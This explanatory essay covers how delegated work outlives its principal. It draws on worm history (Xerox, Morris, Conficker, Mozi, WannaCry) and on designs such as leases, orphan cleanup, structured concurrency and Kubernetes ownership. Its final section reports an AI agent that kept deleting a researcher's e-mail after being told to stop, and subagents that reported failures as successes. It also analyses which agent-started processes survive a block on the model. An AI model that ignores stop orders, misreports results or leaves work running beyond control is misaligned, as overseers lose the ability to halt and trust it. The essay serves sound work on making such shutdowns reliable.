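*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where more than 100 Alto computers shared a network. An Alto could hold only one program in memory at a time, so people tended to close their programs before going home (Cox, 2008, *Worms and Distributed Computations*). The idle machines ran a memory test all night. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them for larger computations.

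Their worm consisted of segments, each on a different machine. Every segment regularly sent its status to all the others. If one was silent for too long, the others presumed it dead and replaced it:

1. The remaining segments gave one of their number the job of finding a new machine.
2. That segment went through the machines in order of their network numbers and asked each one whether it was idle.
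3. A machine running the memory test replied that it was.
4. The segment asked this machine to restart over the network, with the segment as the source of its new program.
5. The machine loaded a copy of the worm and became a segment.

Nothing on the network could force an Alto to restart, so the machine had to accept the request. Users could take a machine back at any time by restarting it, which ended only the segment on that machine. The rest of the worm kept running and looked for another Alto. Shoch and Hupp also left out the software needed to write to a local disk, so the worm could not damage a disk that a user had left in the drive.

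One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines, and in the morning they found dozens of machines crashed. If anyone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon took the machine over and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines. The damaged copy would load onto a new machine and crash there, so the worm was still short of a segment and moved on to the next machine. They couldn't tell which machines still held working segments, and some were in locked rooms.

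They had prepared for something like this with a separate control program that could send a special packet, a short network message, telling every segment of the worm to stop. They sent it, and all worm activity ended. But 100 machines around the building had crashed, and a crashed Alto couldn't run a program to respond to the network, so somebody had to walk to each one and restart it.

Shoch and Hupp mention no segment that survived the stop packet. Most of the damage came earlier, during a night when nobody was watching. This is only one case, on a network with one owner, and the worm's programmers had built in the stop command beforehand.

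They never fully understood why some worms grew out of control, but they found two conditions that could cause it. One was a one-way link, where machine A can send messages to machine B but B's messages don't reach A. B detects no problem, while A receives nothing from B and looks for a replacement. The other was a split network. If a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable and somebody disconnects the device that joins the two halves, each segment treats the other as lost and replaces it. When the halves are reconnected, four machines are running a worm meant for two.

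In both cases a segment wrongly treated a lack of messages from other segments as a sign that they had stopped running. A stop packet sent while the network was split would presumably not have reached any segment in the other half.

It was hard to choose how long a segment should wait before replacing a silent one. Some worms reacted to a single lost packet and created unnecessary segments, while others reacted so slowly that they shrank and died out. Shoch and Hupp made the segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that repeatedly had trouble receiving messages from the others treated itself as faulty and shut down.

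They also wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could automatically shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew past set limits. It logged every segment, which helped them work out what had gone wrong. After this test period the worms ran without trouble until somebody deliberately stopped them. Some ran for weeks, and one for more than a month.

### Worms that nobody agreed to run

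Most of the well-known later worms are malware. Unlike delegated work, malware runs without the consent of the machines' owners, and most of it is designed to resist removal. Both differences affect how long it lasts. A nightly backup, for example, has no defences against an administrator who wants to delete it. Survival times for malware are therefore a poor guide to how long ordinary work outlasts a stop command, and comparing them with those of AI agents requires care.

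The word "principal" also fits malware badly. Malware runs for an attacker, but the right to stop it belongs to the owner of the infected machine, who often doesn't know it is there.

The worm that Robert Morris released in November 1988 falls between an experiment and an attack. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wanted to show how weak network security was. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, describes two limits he built in. Each copy ended when its computer shut down, which typically happened every week or two. The worm also checked whether a computer already had a copy before adding another.

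Morris worried that administrators would defeat the worm by making their computers falsely answer "yes" when it asked whether they already had a copy. He had it copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". He underestimated how often the worm would ask the same computer, and copies built up much faster than shutdowns removed them. Many machines crashed or stopped responding.

The ruling mentions no equivalent of Xerox's stop packet. When Morris realised what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message telling administrators how to kill the worm and keep it from returning. The message arrived too late to help, which the court attributed to network congestion. According to *Tour of the Worm*, a chronology of the incident, administrators had shut down a gateway on the message's route to fight the worm, which delayed the message for almost two days.

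### Conficker after six years

Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, appeared in November 2008. Infected machines contacted a list of internet addresses that changed every day, looking for instructions from the worm's makers. In early 2009 a group that included Microsoft and several antivirus companies began registering or blocking those addresses before the makers could use them. The group slipped twice in March 2009, and the makers reached some of the machines. But the group mostly cut them off, and the makers eventually abandoned the worm.

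A machine that received no new instructions stayed infected and kept contacting the addresses, where the group's servers recorded each attempt. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used these records to follow the worm from February 2009 to September 2014. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

The machines were hard to count because many internet providers keep changing their customers' addresses. In Germany an address typically changed every 24 hours, so a weekly count could include the same machine seven times. In the Netherlands a customer might keep one address for months. Asghari and colleagues instead used the average number of addresses seen per hour. This misses most infected machines at any given moment but allows a fair comparison of how quickly the numbers fell in different countries.

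They fitted a curve to the figures for each of 62 countries. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week:

*N*(*t*) = *H* × e^(−*γt*)

Here *H* is the number of infections at the peak, *t* is the number of weeks since then, and *γ* is the decay rate. The median country had a decay rate of 0.009 a week. At that rate, infections fall by about 37% a year, since e^(−0.009 × 52) ≈ 0.63. The half-life is the time at which e^(−*γt*) equals one half, which is ln 2 / *γ* = 0.693 / 0.009, or about 77 weeks (a year and a half).

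If this rate held, infections would take almost ten years to fall by 99%. In the slowest countries the decay rate was around 0.005, which gives a half-life of about 139 weeks. In the fastest, infections more than halved every year.

These rates combine removals with new infections, so a machine that was cleaned and then reinfected added nothing to the decline. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and that others caught the worm again soon after removing it. Conficker also turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, and blocked access to security websites.

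Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres that collect data on infected machines, pass it to internet providers so they can warn their customers, and help with removal. Asghari and colleagues found that these centres had no measurable effect on how fast Conficker declined. If the centres had no effect at all, a difference at least as large as the observed one would appear more than half the time (p = 0.54). But only about seven of the countries had such centres, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

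The centres seem to have been looking in the right place, since most of the infected machines were on the networks of ordinary internet providers. Participants in the German and Dutch programmes said they had passed on the Conficker data. The providers may have ignored it because nobody was controlling the worm any more. But machines with Conficker were also vulnerable to other attacks. About 15% of the addresses infected with Gameover Zeus, a more dangerous program, also appeared in the Conficker records, although the overlap fell to 6% when the researchers compared the two lists day by day.

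In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than use of the Windows versions it could infect. People with infected machines were apparently slower than average to replace or upgrade them. Some of the decline may therefore have come from owners throwing out old computers without ever learning they had a worm.

Asghari and colleagues describe no command that told infected machines to remove Conficker. The Conficker Working Group had blocked the makers' instructions, so the worm kept running as a task its makers had started but could no longer control. It also escaped its machines' owners whenever somebody tried to remove it and failed, but the study doesn't count those attempts. The 77-week half-life mainly measures how long infections last when few people do anything about them.

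### Mozi after its kill switch

Mozi, which has been infecting routers, cameras and video recorders since 2019, did receive a stop command. Infected devices pass commands and copies of the program directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) reports that police arrested Mozi's makers in June 2021, yet it still found about 17,100 infected devices a day between July 2022 and February 2023.

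In August 2023 Mozi's activity collapsed, first in India and a week later in China. Researchers at the security company ESET looked for the cause and in September found an update that somebody had sent eight times. According to WeLiveSecurity, ESET's research blog, the update killed the running copy of Mozi, replaced it and blocked several network connections. It also set itself to start whenever the device did, as Mozi had done.

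The update that shut down the Mozi botnet carried the correct digital signature, which only someone with the makers' private keys could produce. ESET's *Infamous IoT botnet Mozi taken down via a kill switch* (2023) names two possible senders, Mozi's creator and Chinese law enforcement, perhaps with the creator's forced cooperation. Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet* reported that only a small fraction of the infected devices remained active afterwards.

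Two years later Mozi was common again. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen looked for it in two ways during 2025 (*MoZombie*). They set up about 2,000 otherwise unused internet addresses that accepted connections and recorded what infected devices sent. They also queried infected devices for lists of other infected devices, then contacted those. Together these methods found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day.

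| | July 2022 to February 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Infected devices a day | about 17,100 | about 12,500 |
| Median lifetime of a device's ID | 7.3 hours | 10.4 hours |
| Mean lifetime of a device's ID | 41 hours | 49 hours |

The daily number of infected devices appears to have fallen by 27%, but the two teams counted differently. Böck and colleagues' figure of 17,100 is corrected for devices that change address. Their uncorrected count was about 20,700 addresses a day, and if that is the better match for the 2025 figure, the fall was 40%. Mozi was already losing about 1.3 devices a day before the kill switch, which would have removed roughly 1,200 by the middle of 2025. The lasting effect of the kill switch may therefore have been somewhere between 3,000 and 7,000 fewer infected devices a day.

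ESET tracked more than 200,000 different infected devices in 2023, according to Dark Reading. That figure is a total over many months, so it is much larger than a daily average would be. The 12,500 for 2025 is a daily average, so the difference of about 94% between the two doesn't measure how effective the kill switch was.

Some of the devices in the 2025 count may never have received the kill switch, or may have failed to install it. Others may have been infected with Mozi after the kill switch was sent, either again or for the first time. Researchers can't use the IDs to tell these groups apart, because Mozi creates a new ID every time a device restarts. An ID may have a short lifetime only because somebody switched a router off and on. Before anyone had sent a kill switch, nearly half of the IDs that Böck and colleagues saw each day were new.

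Long lifetimes don't show that an infection survived the kill switch either. Mohammed and colleagues found 83 IDs that stayed active throughout their survey of the devices' contact lists, but the survey began in March 2025, about a year and a half after the kill switch. Even these devices could have become infected in between.

The indirect evidence points towards new infections. If only a small fraction of devices still worked in late 2023, most of those active in 2025 must have caught Mozi since then. The clearest case is in Pakistan, where the number of infected devices rose sharply from early September 2025, going from 4 to 1,014 at one internet provider. Mohammed and colleagues found that devices changing address could not explain the rise. They suspect that the provider's network had gained old devices with known security flaws.

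The countries where Mozi was most common had also changed. Greece had about 9% of the infected devices in the earlier survey but was not among the top ten countries in 2025, which included Algeria, Morocco, Iran and Pakistan. Even so, ESET may have missed a large group of infected devices in late 2023.

A few missed devices would have been enough to start the recovery, because every infected device carries a full copy of Mozi and can pass it on. If a kill switch reached 99% of 17,000 devices, the remaining 170 would need to double only about six times to pass 12,500, which would take just over six months at one doubling a month. While stopping 99% of the copies of an ordinary program removes 99% of the problem, the long-run number of copies of a worm depends much more on how many vulnerable machines there are than on how many copies were stopped.

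That supply seems steady. Mozi uses only old security flaws, yet the daily count hardly changed during most of 2025, so either owners were not fixing their devices or new vulnerable ones kept appearing. Nobody seems to be managing the worm. Mohammed and colleagues found five versions of the program and five sets of instructions in circulation, and saw no new ones while they were watching.

A small number of long-lived devices also help hold the network together. Each infected device keeps a list of up to 128 others and doesn't drop those that still respond, so a device that stays on for months ends up on many lists. The 83 IDs that lasted throughout the survey were only 0.02% of the total, but 71% of the others had listed at least one of them. Mohammed and colleagues suggest that removing such devices could break up the network, though they did not test this.

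Böck and colleagues point out that ten internet providers could also have isolated most of Mozi without relying on the malware to respond, since more than 80% of the infected devices in the earlier survey were on their networks.

If the kill switch missed a device, the worm escaped at the second point, where the stop doesn't reach the task. If a device caught Mozi again, the escape is closer to the fourth, where a copy carries on. No escape rate is available for either group because nobody has published how many devices received the command and how many of those obeyed it. The 2025 count is 73% of the earlier one, but this doesn't measure the share that escaped, because the worm could have returned to that level even if the kill switch had stopped nearly every copy.

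### Worms with a built-in stop

Mozi's kill switch had to reach every device. Some worms instead contain a rule for when to stop, so each copy can apply it without receiving a command.

Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, used the date as its stop signal. It was programmed to spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, attack the White House website from the 20th to the 28th, and then do nothing. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted more than 359,000 infected machines on 19 July. The worm stopped spreading at midnight, on schedule.

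The date rule had only paused the worm, which started again on 1 August. By the end of that day, Moore and colleagues had counted about 275,000 infected addresses, 23% fewer than on 19 July. They attributed the drop to owners who had fixed the security flaw in the meantime. Restarting a machine removed the worm from memory, but a machine that still had the flaw could catch it again, according to CAIDA, the research group where Moore and colleagues worked.

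Each copy took the date from its own machine's clock, which might be wrong. Just before 1 August, specialists disagreed about how the worm would return. Some believed that existing copies would stay dormant until somebody restarted the machine. CERT, a US centre for computer security incidents, warned that enough infected machines had wrong clocks to cause a new outbreak. Bellovin (2001), a security researcher writing to a mailing list for network engineers, thought that less plausible and worried more that someone would release new copies. In either case, a single copy running on the wrong date could infect machines with correct clocks, which would then start spreading the worm themselves.

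CodeRedII, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw, was set to stop spreading for good on 1 October 2001. It also opened a backdoor that let outsiders control the machine remotely. Even if every copy stopped spreading on time, that would not by itself close the backdoor.

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them, had a different kind of built-in stop. It checked a web address and encrypted nothing if the address answered. In May 2017 the security researcher Marcus Hutchins found the address in the worm's code, unregistered, and registered it, as TechSpot's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers* recounts. Kryptos Logic, where Hutchins worked, reports in *WannaCry* (2017) that newly infected machines also stopped passing the worm on. In about two weeks the company saw roughly 727,000 IP addresses that probably belonged to victims.

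Unlike Mozi's kill switch, WannaCry's also worked on machines infected later, because their copies ran the same check. It did not work on copies with a different address in their code. On 15 May 2017, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new version that had a different address but was otherwise much the same, and the company had to register that second address to stop it.

The switch also left the worm on many machines. In one week in December 2018, the original address received about 17 million contacts from nearly 630,000 IP addresses in 194 countries, according to Cyware. More than two years after the outbreak, Sophos was still recording a rise in detections, which suggests that many owners had not installed the updates that would have kept it out.

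WannaCry stops only if it gets a reply from the address. If a company's network blocks the address, a copy inside that network gets no reply and runs as if nobody had registered the address. Under a lease, by contrast, a task that loses contact has to stop. By December 2018 Kryptos Logic had moved the address to Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks meant to knock them offline. Somebody has to keep the address running for as long as copies of WannaCry still check it.

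## Which designs make delegated work end with its principal?

Several designs, including leases, are meant to end work whose principal has vanished without sending a stop command, perhaps because a laptop has died or a firm has closed. Each sometimes ends work that somebody still wants, and some only help if part of the system survives to start the clean-up.

### Leases and heartbeats

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed time-limited leases for shared files. Computers on a network kept local copies of files from a central server, which had to make sure that nobody used an old copy after a file changed. The server gave each computer a lease on its copy, for ten seconds, say, and would not change the file during that time without the computer's approval. If the computer had crashed and could not answer, the server waited for the lease to run out before making the change, so the crash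 could delay everyone else by at most ten seconds.

The principal's machine can give a task permission to run for a fixed term and keep renewing that permission. The renewals can be heartbeats, short messages sent at regular intervals to show that the sender is still running. If the principal's machine vanishes, the renewals stop, and the task ends when its term runs out.

This gives a limit on how long the task can overrun. Suppose the lease lasts for a time *T*, and the principal vanishes at a time *a* after the last renewal. The task then has *T* − *a* left. If its clock runs slow, it will stop a little late, by at most *e*:

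overrun ≤ (*T* − *a*) + *e*

In the worst case, the principal vanishes just after a renewal, so *a* is zero and the overrun can reach *T* + *e*. The table below is for a principal that renews after each third of the term and a task whose clock runs 0.01% slow.

| | 60-second lease | 24-hour lease |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals per day | 4,320 | 3 |
| Clock error over one term | 0.006 seconds | about 9 seconds |
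| Longest overrun | just over 60 seconds | 24 hours and 9 seconds |
| Longest network fault that wanted work is sure to survive | about 40 seconds | about 16 hours |

The clock error is tiny compared with the lease term. A shorter term reduces how long a task can outlive its principal, but it also gives wanted work less protection from network faults. If a task must end within a minute of losing its principal, a 40-second network fault could kill it while the principal is still there.

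Gray and Cheriton point out that a lease can fail if the holder's clock is too slow or the server's is too fast, because the holder may go on using a lease that has expired by the server's clock. The opposite errors only make the holder renew too early. To be safe, the holder shortens the lease by the time the grant took to arrive, plus an allowance for clock error.

The formula also assumes that something stops the task the moment its lease ends. Under cooperative cancellation, the task has to check the lease itself, and a task stuck in a loop may never do so. A separate program on the same machine can check the lease and stop the task instead, but a supervisor that restarts crashed programs may then treat the stop as a crash and restart the task with a new lease.

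A lease is also no use if it is renewed whether or not anyone wants the work. If the scheduler that produced the departed accountant's weekly report also renewed the report's lease, the report would never stop. A heartbeat shows only that a program is running. To find out whether anyone still wants the report, the firm would have to make a person renew the lease, which takes more effort and makes missed renewals more likely.

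Leases can also expire in large numbers at once if the system that renews them fails, as in Amazon's outage of October 2025.

### Orphans of remote calls

A remote procedure call lets a program run a function on another machine and wait for the result. If the caller's machine crashes, the function keeps running, and it may have made further calls to other machines. Nelson (1981), in *Remote Procedure Call*, refers to these leftover calls as orphans. They are a particular problem when the crashed machine restarts and repeats the call, because the old and new calls can interfere with each other. Nelson worked out three ways to get rid of orphans but did not build any of them.

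With extermination, each machine keeps a list of the machines it has called. When it restarts after a crash, it sends them all an instruction to kill the calls it had made, and they pass the instruction on to any machines that those calls had called in turn. This adds very little overhead in normal use, since a machine usually updates its list only the first time it calls another one. But if the crashed machine never restarts, it never sends the instruction. And if a machine on its list is down or cut off, the restarted machine can't confirm that all its orphans are dead and could wait forever.

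Expiration attaches a time limit to every call. Any calls made in turn inherit the same limit, and a program on each machine regularly looks for work that has passed its limit and kills it. No machine has to contact another, so this works even if the caller never comes back. Too short a limit kills calls that would have finished, so Nelson set a long one and used expiration as a fallback for when extermination fails.

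A restarted machine that relies on expiration must wait twice the interval, plus the clock error, to guarantee that its orphans are gone. One interval lets the time limit run out, and the other covers the wait for the checking program, which runs only once per interval. Likewise, if a program checks a 60-second lease only once a minute, the task can overrun by two minutes.

Reincarnation, the third method, doesn't need synchronised clocks. Every message carries the number of the current "epoch". When an extermination fails, the machine that attempted it moves to a higher number and kills all the work it is doing for other machines. Any machine that receives a message with the higher number does the same. In one of Nelson's examples, a machine crashes while 11 remote calls are in progress, leaving five orphans. Reincarnation kills all five, along with five calls unrelated to the crashed machine.

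In a gentler version, each machine contacts the machines it is working for and kills only the work of those that don't answer. In the example, that kills just the five orphans. But every machine on the network has to make these checks, and Nelson warned that on a very large network, a failed clean-up involving three machines could eventually cause millions of machines to make them.

| Method | What it needs to survive a crash | If the caller's machine never returns | Work it may kill |
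|---|---|---|---|
| Extermination | Stored lists of machines | Orphans can keep running | Calls made by the crashed machine |
| Expiration | Clocks with a known maximum error | Orphans end after the time limit | Any call that takes too long |
| Reincarnation | A stored epoch number | Orphans end when a higher number reaches them | All remote work |
| Gentle reincarnation | A stored epoch number and list of callers | Orphans end when a higher number reaches them | Work for any caller that doesn't answer |

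Nelson also describes a proposal by the computer scientist Butler Lampson that is similar to a renewable lease. A task that reaches its time limit requests more time from its caller, and the request goes up the chain to the program that made the first call. If a machine in the chain has crashed, the task ends. This allows much shorter time limits without ending slow work that is still wanted, but it requires more messages.

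None of these methods undoes what an orphan has already done. If an orphan dies after changing only one of two files that should match, the files are left inconsistent. For programs that can't tolerate this, Nelson recommended transactions, which make a group of changes take effect together or not at all. He noted that the transaction recovery system removes its own orphans, so these programs might not need his methods. Other orphans do little harm, such as one that only reads a file. Ravindran and Chanson (1989), in *Failure Transparency in Remote Procedure Calls*, argued that applications can tolerate some kinds of failure, so recovery methods may not need to be so strict.

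### Structured concurrency

Nelson's methods clean up after a failure. Structured concurrency is a way of writing programs so that tasks are less likely to be left over in the first place. A programmer starts tasks inside a marked block of code, and the program can't leave the block until every task in it has finished. With Trio, a library for the programming language Python, it looks like this:

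```
async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
    nursery.start_soon(copy_prices)
    nursery.start_soon(write_log)
print("Both tasks have ended")
```

Trio calls the block a nursery. Each `start_soon` line starts a task without waiting for it to finish, so the two tasks run at the same time. The program then waits at the end of the indented lines and prints its message only after both tasks have ended.

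Nathaniel J. Smith, who created Trio, argued for this design in *Notes on structured concurrency* (2018). He compared the usual ways of starting a background task, such as Go's `go` statement, with `goto`, an instruction in early languages that could jump to any point in a program. In the late 1960s Edsger Dijkstra argued that `goto` made it impossible to understand one part of a program without reading the rest, and most later languages removed or restricted it.

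Smith argues that `go` causes the same difficulty. A function can start a background task and return while the task is still running. A programmer who calls the function can't know this without reading its code and the code of every function it calls. The program may then close a file that the task is still using. If the task fails, no caller is waiting to receive the error, so many systems discard it.

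If one task in a nursery fails, Trio cancels the others, waits for them to clean up, and passes the error to the code that opened the nursery. A failure higher up also ends the tasks below it. But Trio's cancellation is cooperative, so it takes effect only at certain points in a task's code, and the nursery waits until the task reaches one. A task that never does will hold up the rest of the program. People are more likely to notice a program that hangs than an escaped task, though the hang may be worse for them.

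The rule applies to tasks within one program. It does not automatically cover work on another machine or a helper process that has detached itself, though control groups or Windows job objects can handle detached processes on a single machine. The tasks also carry on, and the nursery waits for them, even if the person who started the program has left for good or nobody wants the result.

Some useful work has to outlast the function that starts it. A programmer in an online *Discussion* of Smith's essay gave the example of the forum software Discourse, which records a visit to a page after it has finished producing the page. Trio allows this if the programmer passes the function a nursery that was opened elsewhere. The task can then outlive the function but not that nursery. Smith defends this exception by arguing that anyone reading the code can see where the nursery is passed. But a programmer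 could open one nursery when the program starts and pass it to every function, which would let tasks last as long as the program.

Smith's evidence that nurseries make programs better comes mainly from his own experience. He compared two programs that speed up network connections by trying several at once. The one built with Twisted, an older Python library, had almost 600 lines and at least one bug, while his Trio version was less than a fifteenth as long. Smith created Trio and chose this single example, which doesn't measure how many tasks outlive their creators.

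According to HappyCoders' *Structured Concurrency in Java 27 with StructuredTaskScope*, Java 27 includes structured concurrency as a preview that programmers have to switch on, and it is due to become a standard feature in Java 28, expected in March 2027. The article's example is a function that loads an order, a customer record and an invoice template at the same time. If loading the order fails, the old version of the function can return while the other two tasks are still running. In the new version, the failure interrupts both.

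Java also raises an error if a program uses one of these blocks after leaving it, or starts a task in it from a thread that does not own it, according to InfoQ's *JEP 533 Tightens Exception Handling in Java's Structured Concurrency for JDK 27* (2026). But Java stops tasks by interrupting them, so the lost interrupts that Sethi and colleagues found in Java programs could still keep a block from finishing.

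Kotlin, Swift and Python's own standard library have similar blocks. These languages and Java all still let programmers start background tasks outside such a block. Smith thinks the full benefit comes only when the older ways of starting tasks are gone, because otherwise any function might still leave something running. Removing them would break a huge amount of existing software, so both will probably remain.

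### Ownership records

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, keeps a record of everything it manages. Each record can list another record as its owner. For example, to run a web shop, an engineer creates a record called a Deployment, which states what program to run and how many copies. Kubernetes then creates a ReplicaSet, which keeps that number of copies running, and a Pod for each copy. The ReplicaSet's record lists the Deployment as its owner, and each Pod's record lists the ReplicaSet.

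When the engineer deletes the Deployment, a program called the garbage collector finds that the ReplicaSet's owner is gone and deletes the ReplicaSet. It then deletes the Pods for the same reason. The records identify owners by a unique ID as well as a name, so a new Deployment with the same name doesn't prevent the old Pods from being deleted.

This depends on every record naming its owner. Suppose a program in one of the shop's Pods asks Kubernetes to create another Pod to compare prices, and the programmer forgot to fill in the owner:

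| Item | Recorded owner | After the engineer deletes the Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| ReplicaSet | Deployment | deleted |
| Three shop Pods | ReplicaSet | deleted |
| Price-comparison Pod | none | still running |

The garbage collector deletes an item only if the item has recorded owners and none of them still exist. The price-comparison Pod has no recorded owners, so the collector leaves it alone, as it would a Pod that an engineer created by hand and wants to keep. If the engineer meant to shut down the whole shop, the price-comparison Pod should have stopped too, but the stop command did not reach it.

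Automatic cleanup can also delete work that is still wanted. Kubernetes divides its objects into groups called namespaces. If an object names an owner in a different namespace, Kubernetes treats the owner as missing and may delete the object.

Engineers can also delete a record but keep the items below it, so they can replace the record without interrupting the service. When someone deletes a StatefulSet, a kind of record often used for databases, Kubernetes by default keeps the disks that hold its data. This exception is sensible because losing a customer database is usually much worse than paying for a disk nobody needs, but it also lets forgotten disks build up.

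Deleting a program's record does not guarantee that the program has stopped. If the machine running a Pod is cut off from the network, an engineer can force Kubernetes to delete the Pod's record without waiting for confirmation that the Pod has stopped. Its containers may keep running on that machine.

The biggest limitation is that owners in Kubernetes are records rather than people. If the engineer leaves the company and nobody deletes the Deployment, Kubernetes will keep the shop running for years and replace any copy that crashes. Ownership records let one command stop more of the work, but someone still has to send it. A company could put a lease on the Deployment, so that it and everything below it are deleted unless a person renews the lease.

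### Budgets, rate caps and credentials

Another approach is to control something every task needs, such as money or permission to change data. The principal then doesn't need a list of the tasks.

A prepaid budget ends work even if the principal has vanished, but how soon depends on the work's hourly cost. With £200 left, a task that costs £50 an hour can run for four hours, while one that costs 5p an hour can run for more than five months. If the budget refills every month, the cheaper task never runs out of money. Budgets are therefore much better at stopping an expensive runaway loop than a cheap forgotten server.

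They also depend on up-to-date figures. If a cloud provider updates its record of spending only every eight hours, the £50-an-hour task could overspend by £400 before the provider blocks it. The provider can avoid this by checking the budget before each action, but that slows every action slightly. A fixed budget may also cut off a shop on its busiest day of the year, as well as a runaway loop.

A rate cap limits how much a task can do in a given time. It doesn't end the task, but it gives people more time to react. Knight Capital's faulty router made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. With a cap of 100 orders a minute, it could have sent at most 4,500 orders in that time, though the cap would also have delayed genuine orders. A limit works only if every action has to pass through it, and Knight's orders did not all have to pass through its account limit.

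Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens that a program uses to prove it has permission to act. If a principal revokes a credential, every task that relies on it loses access, including helpers on machines the principal has never heard of. This is a big advantage over commands, which have to find each task. But someone has to revoke the credential, so revocation doesn't help when the principal has vanished. A credential that expires on its own solves this problem. It works like a lease, except that the service the task is using enforces the expiry, so the task doesn't have to cooperate.

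Revocation has gaps too:

- Some services check a credential only when a connection opens. Changing a password in the database PostgreSQL, for example, does not close connections that are already open.
- Some services accept a signed token without contacting whoever issued it, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires.
- A task with permission to create credentials may have made itself a second one.
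- The task's process may keep running and using up processor time, even though it can no longer get into the service.

A program that loses access partway through a task can leave changes half finished. For example, it might charge a customer's card but be cut off before it records the order. If several programs share a credential, revoking it stops all of them, so an administrator may be reluctant to revoke it. Giving each task its own credential avoids that problem, but someone then has many more credentials to manage.

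Checks at the point of action also help with a weakness in leases. A machine can freeze just after a task has checked its lease, then resume an hour later, when the lease has expired, and let the task write its results. The storage system can prevent this by giving each new lease a higher number and rejecting writes that carry an old one. A similar check at the moment of writing would probably have stopped the delayed program that overwrote a newer plan in Amazon's outage.

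### Run until stopped, or stop unless renewed

Most of the software in the earlier sections runs until somebody stops it, so a forgotten task can run for years. A lease changes the default so that work stops unless somebody renews it, though a forgotten renewal can then end something important.

Whether a lease is worth requiring depends heavily on what happens when it expires. Suppose a company rents 1,000 machines at $400 a year each and doesn't need 300 of them. If owners must renew every machine once a year, and nobody renews those 300, the company saves $120,000 a year. But suppose the owners of 1% of the other 700 machines miss the reminder. If expiry deletes a machine, and each loss costs the company $20,000, those seven mistakes cost $140,000, more than the company saved. If expiry only switches the machine off and keeps its data, each mistake might cost $2,000, or $14,000 in all,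 and the renewal rule is clearly worth having.

The best measurement of the difference covers only the overhead of renewing leases. Gray and Cheriton recorded file traffic from one computer in their laboratory and used it to model different lease lengths. With ten-second leases, the server handled 4.5% more traffic than with leases that never expired. When they modelled a slower network, on which a message and its reply took a tenth of a second, ten-second leases slowed responses by 10.1% and 30-second leases by 3.6%. The figures come from file access in the 1980s, but they suggest that renewals can add fairly little overhead even when leases are short.

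Gray and Cheriton also describe a system that changed its default in the opposite direction. In the first version of the Andrew file system, computers had to check with the server each time they opened a file, even if they already had a copy. This overloaded the server as the network grew. In the next version, computers could keep using their copies until the server told them a file had changed. That reduced the load, but a computer the server couldn't reach might go on using old data. To limit this problem, the designers had computers check every ten minutes. Gray and Cheriton thought a short lease would have been enough.

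Neither example shows how many abandoned or escaped tasks a change of default would prevent. The fall in comatose servers from 34% to 8% doesn't either, because Koomey and Taylor report no change of default. A company that changed its default would also have to decide which work to exempt. If it let owners mark a machine "never expires", some would do so just to avoid the reminders, and those machines could still be forgotten.

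## Do AI agents already leave work running after they are stopped?

AI agents start their work through the same operating systems, schedulers and cloud services as everyone else, so that work can outlast them in the same ways, and it already does. Users of several coding tools have reported programs that kept running after they pressed stop, and in February 2026 an agent kept running commands to delete a researcher's e-mail while she told it to stop. We can't tell from these individual cases how often a stop fails.

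### What an agent can start

An AI agent works in a loop. A program on the user's machine sends the conversation so far to a language model, which usually runs on another company's servers. If the model's reply includes a command, the program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.

A subagent works the same way, so it needs the model at every step. But an agent can also start ordinary programs, scheduled jobs and cloud machines that don't need a model. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, lets users start "shell jobs" from the screen that lists their agents. According to Anthropic's documentation, a shell job runs a command without ever calling the model.

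Suppose a company discovers that an agent is misbehaving and blocks its access to the model:

| What the agent had started | Needs the model? | After the company blocks the model |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent | yes | can't take its next step |
| Test program | no | runs until it finishes or somebody kills it |
| Nightly cron job that runs a script | no | starts again every night |
| Scheduled job that prompts the agent | yes | comes due, but nothing gets done until access returns |
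| Rented cloud machine | no | keeps running and costing money |

Some evidence suggests that losing the model does end the work that depends on it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to chat apps, files and the command line. One agent used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. When the researchers asked it about politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of a Hong Kong newspaper owner, the model provider's service broke off with an "unknown error" and the agent could not finish its answer.

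A short interruption may only delay an agent. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code describe a setting that makes the agent retry after some temporary errors, by default up to 300 times. The notes also describe a bug in which subagents that hit a usage limit reported the error as a successful result, so the parent agent could not tell they had failed.

Blocking the model can also make the clean-up harder. The agent's conversation may be the only convenient record of what the agent started, and the agent may be the easiest tool for shutting those things down. If the company blocks the model first, somebody has to find the test program and the cloud machine by hand. If the agent uses a model stored on the owner's own computer, no outside provider can block it.

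### Stop buttons that left programs running

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In October 2025, a user reported in *1.7.11*, a thread on Cursor's forum, that they had stopped the agent while it was running a PowerShell script on Windows. Cursor's terminal showed "Cancelled", but the script kept running until it ended by itself. The thread's title refers to zombie processes, but this process was still live.

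Melnychuk (2026), in *terminal*, a patch for the code editor Zed, repaired a similar fault. It worked roughly like this:

1. The agent ran a command in a shell, and the shell started another program, such as `sleep`.
2. The user pressed Stop, and Zed asked the operating system for the number of the process group in the foreground.
3. Zed passed this number to a function that kills a single process. A group has the same number as the process that leads it, so only the shell ended.
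4. The programs that the shell had started became orphans and kept running.

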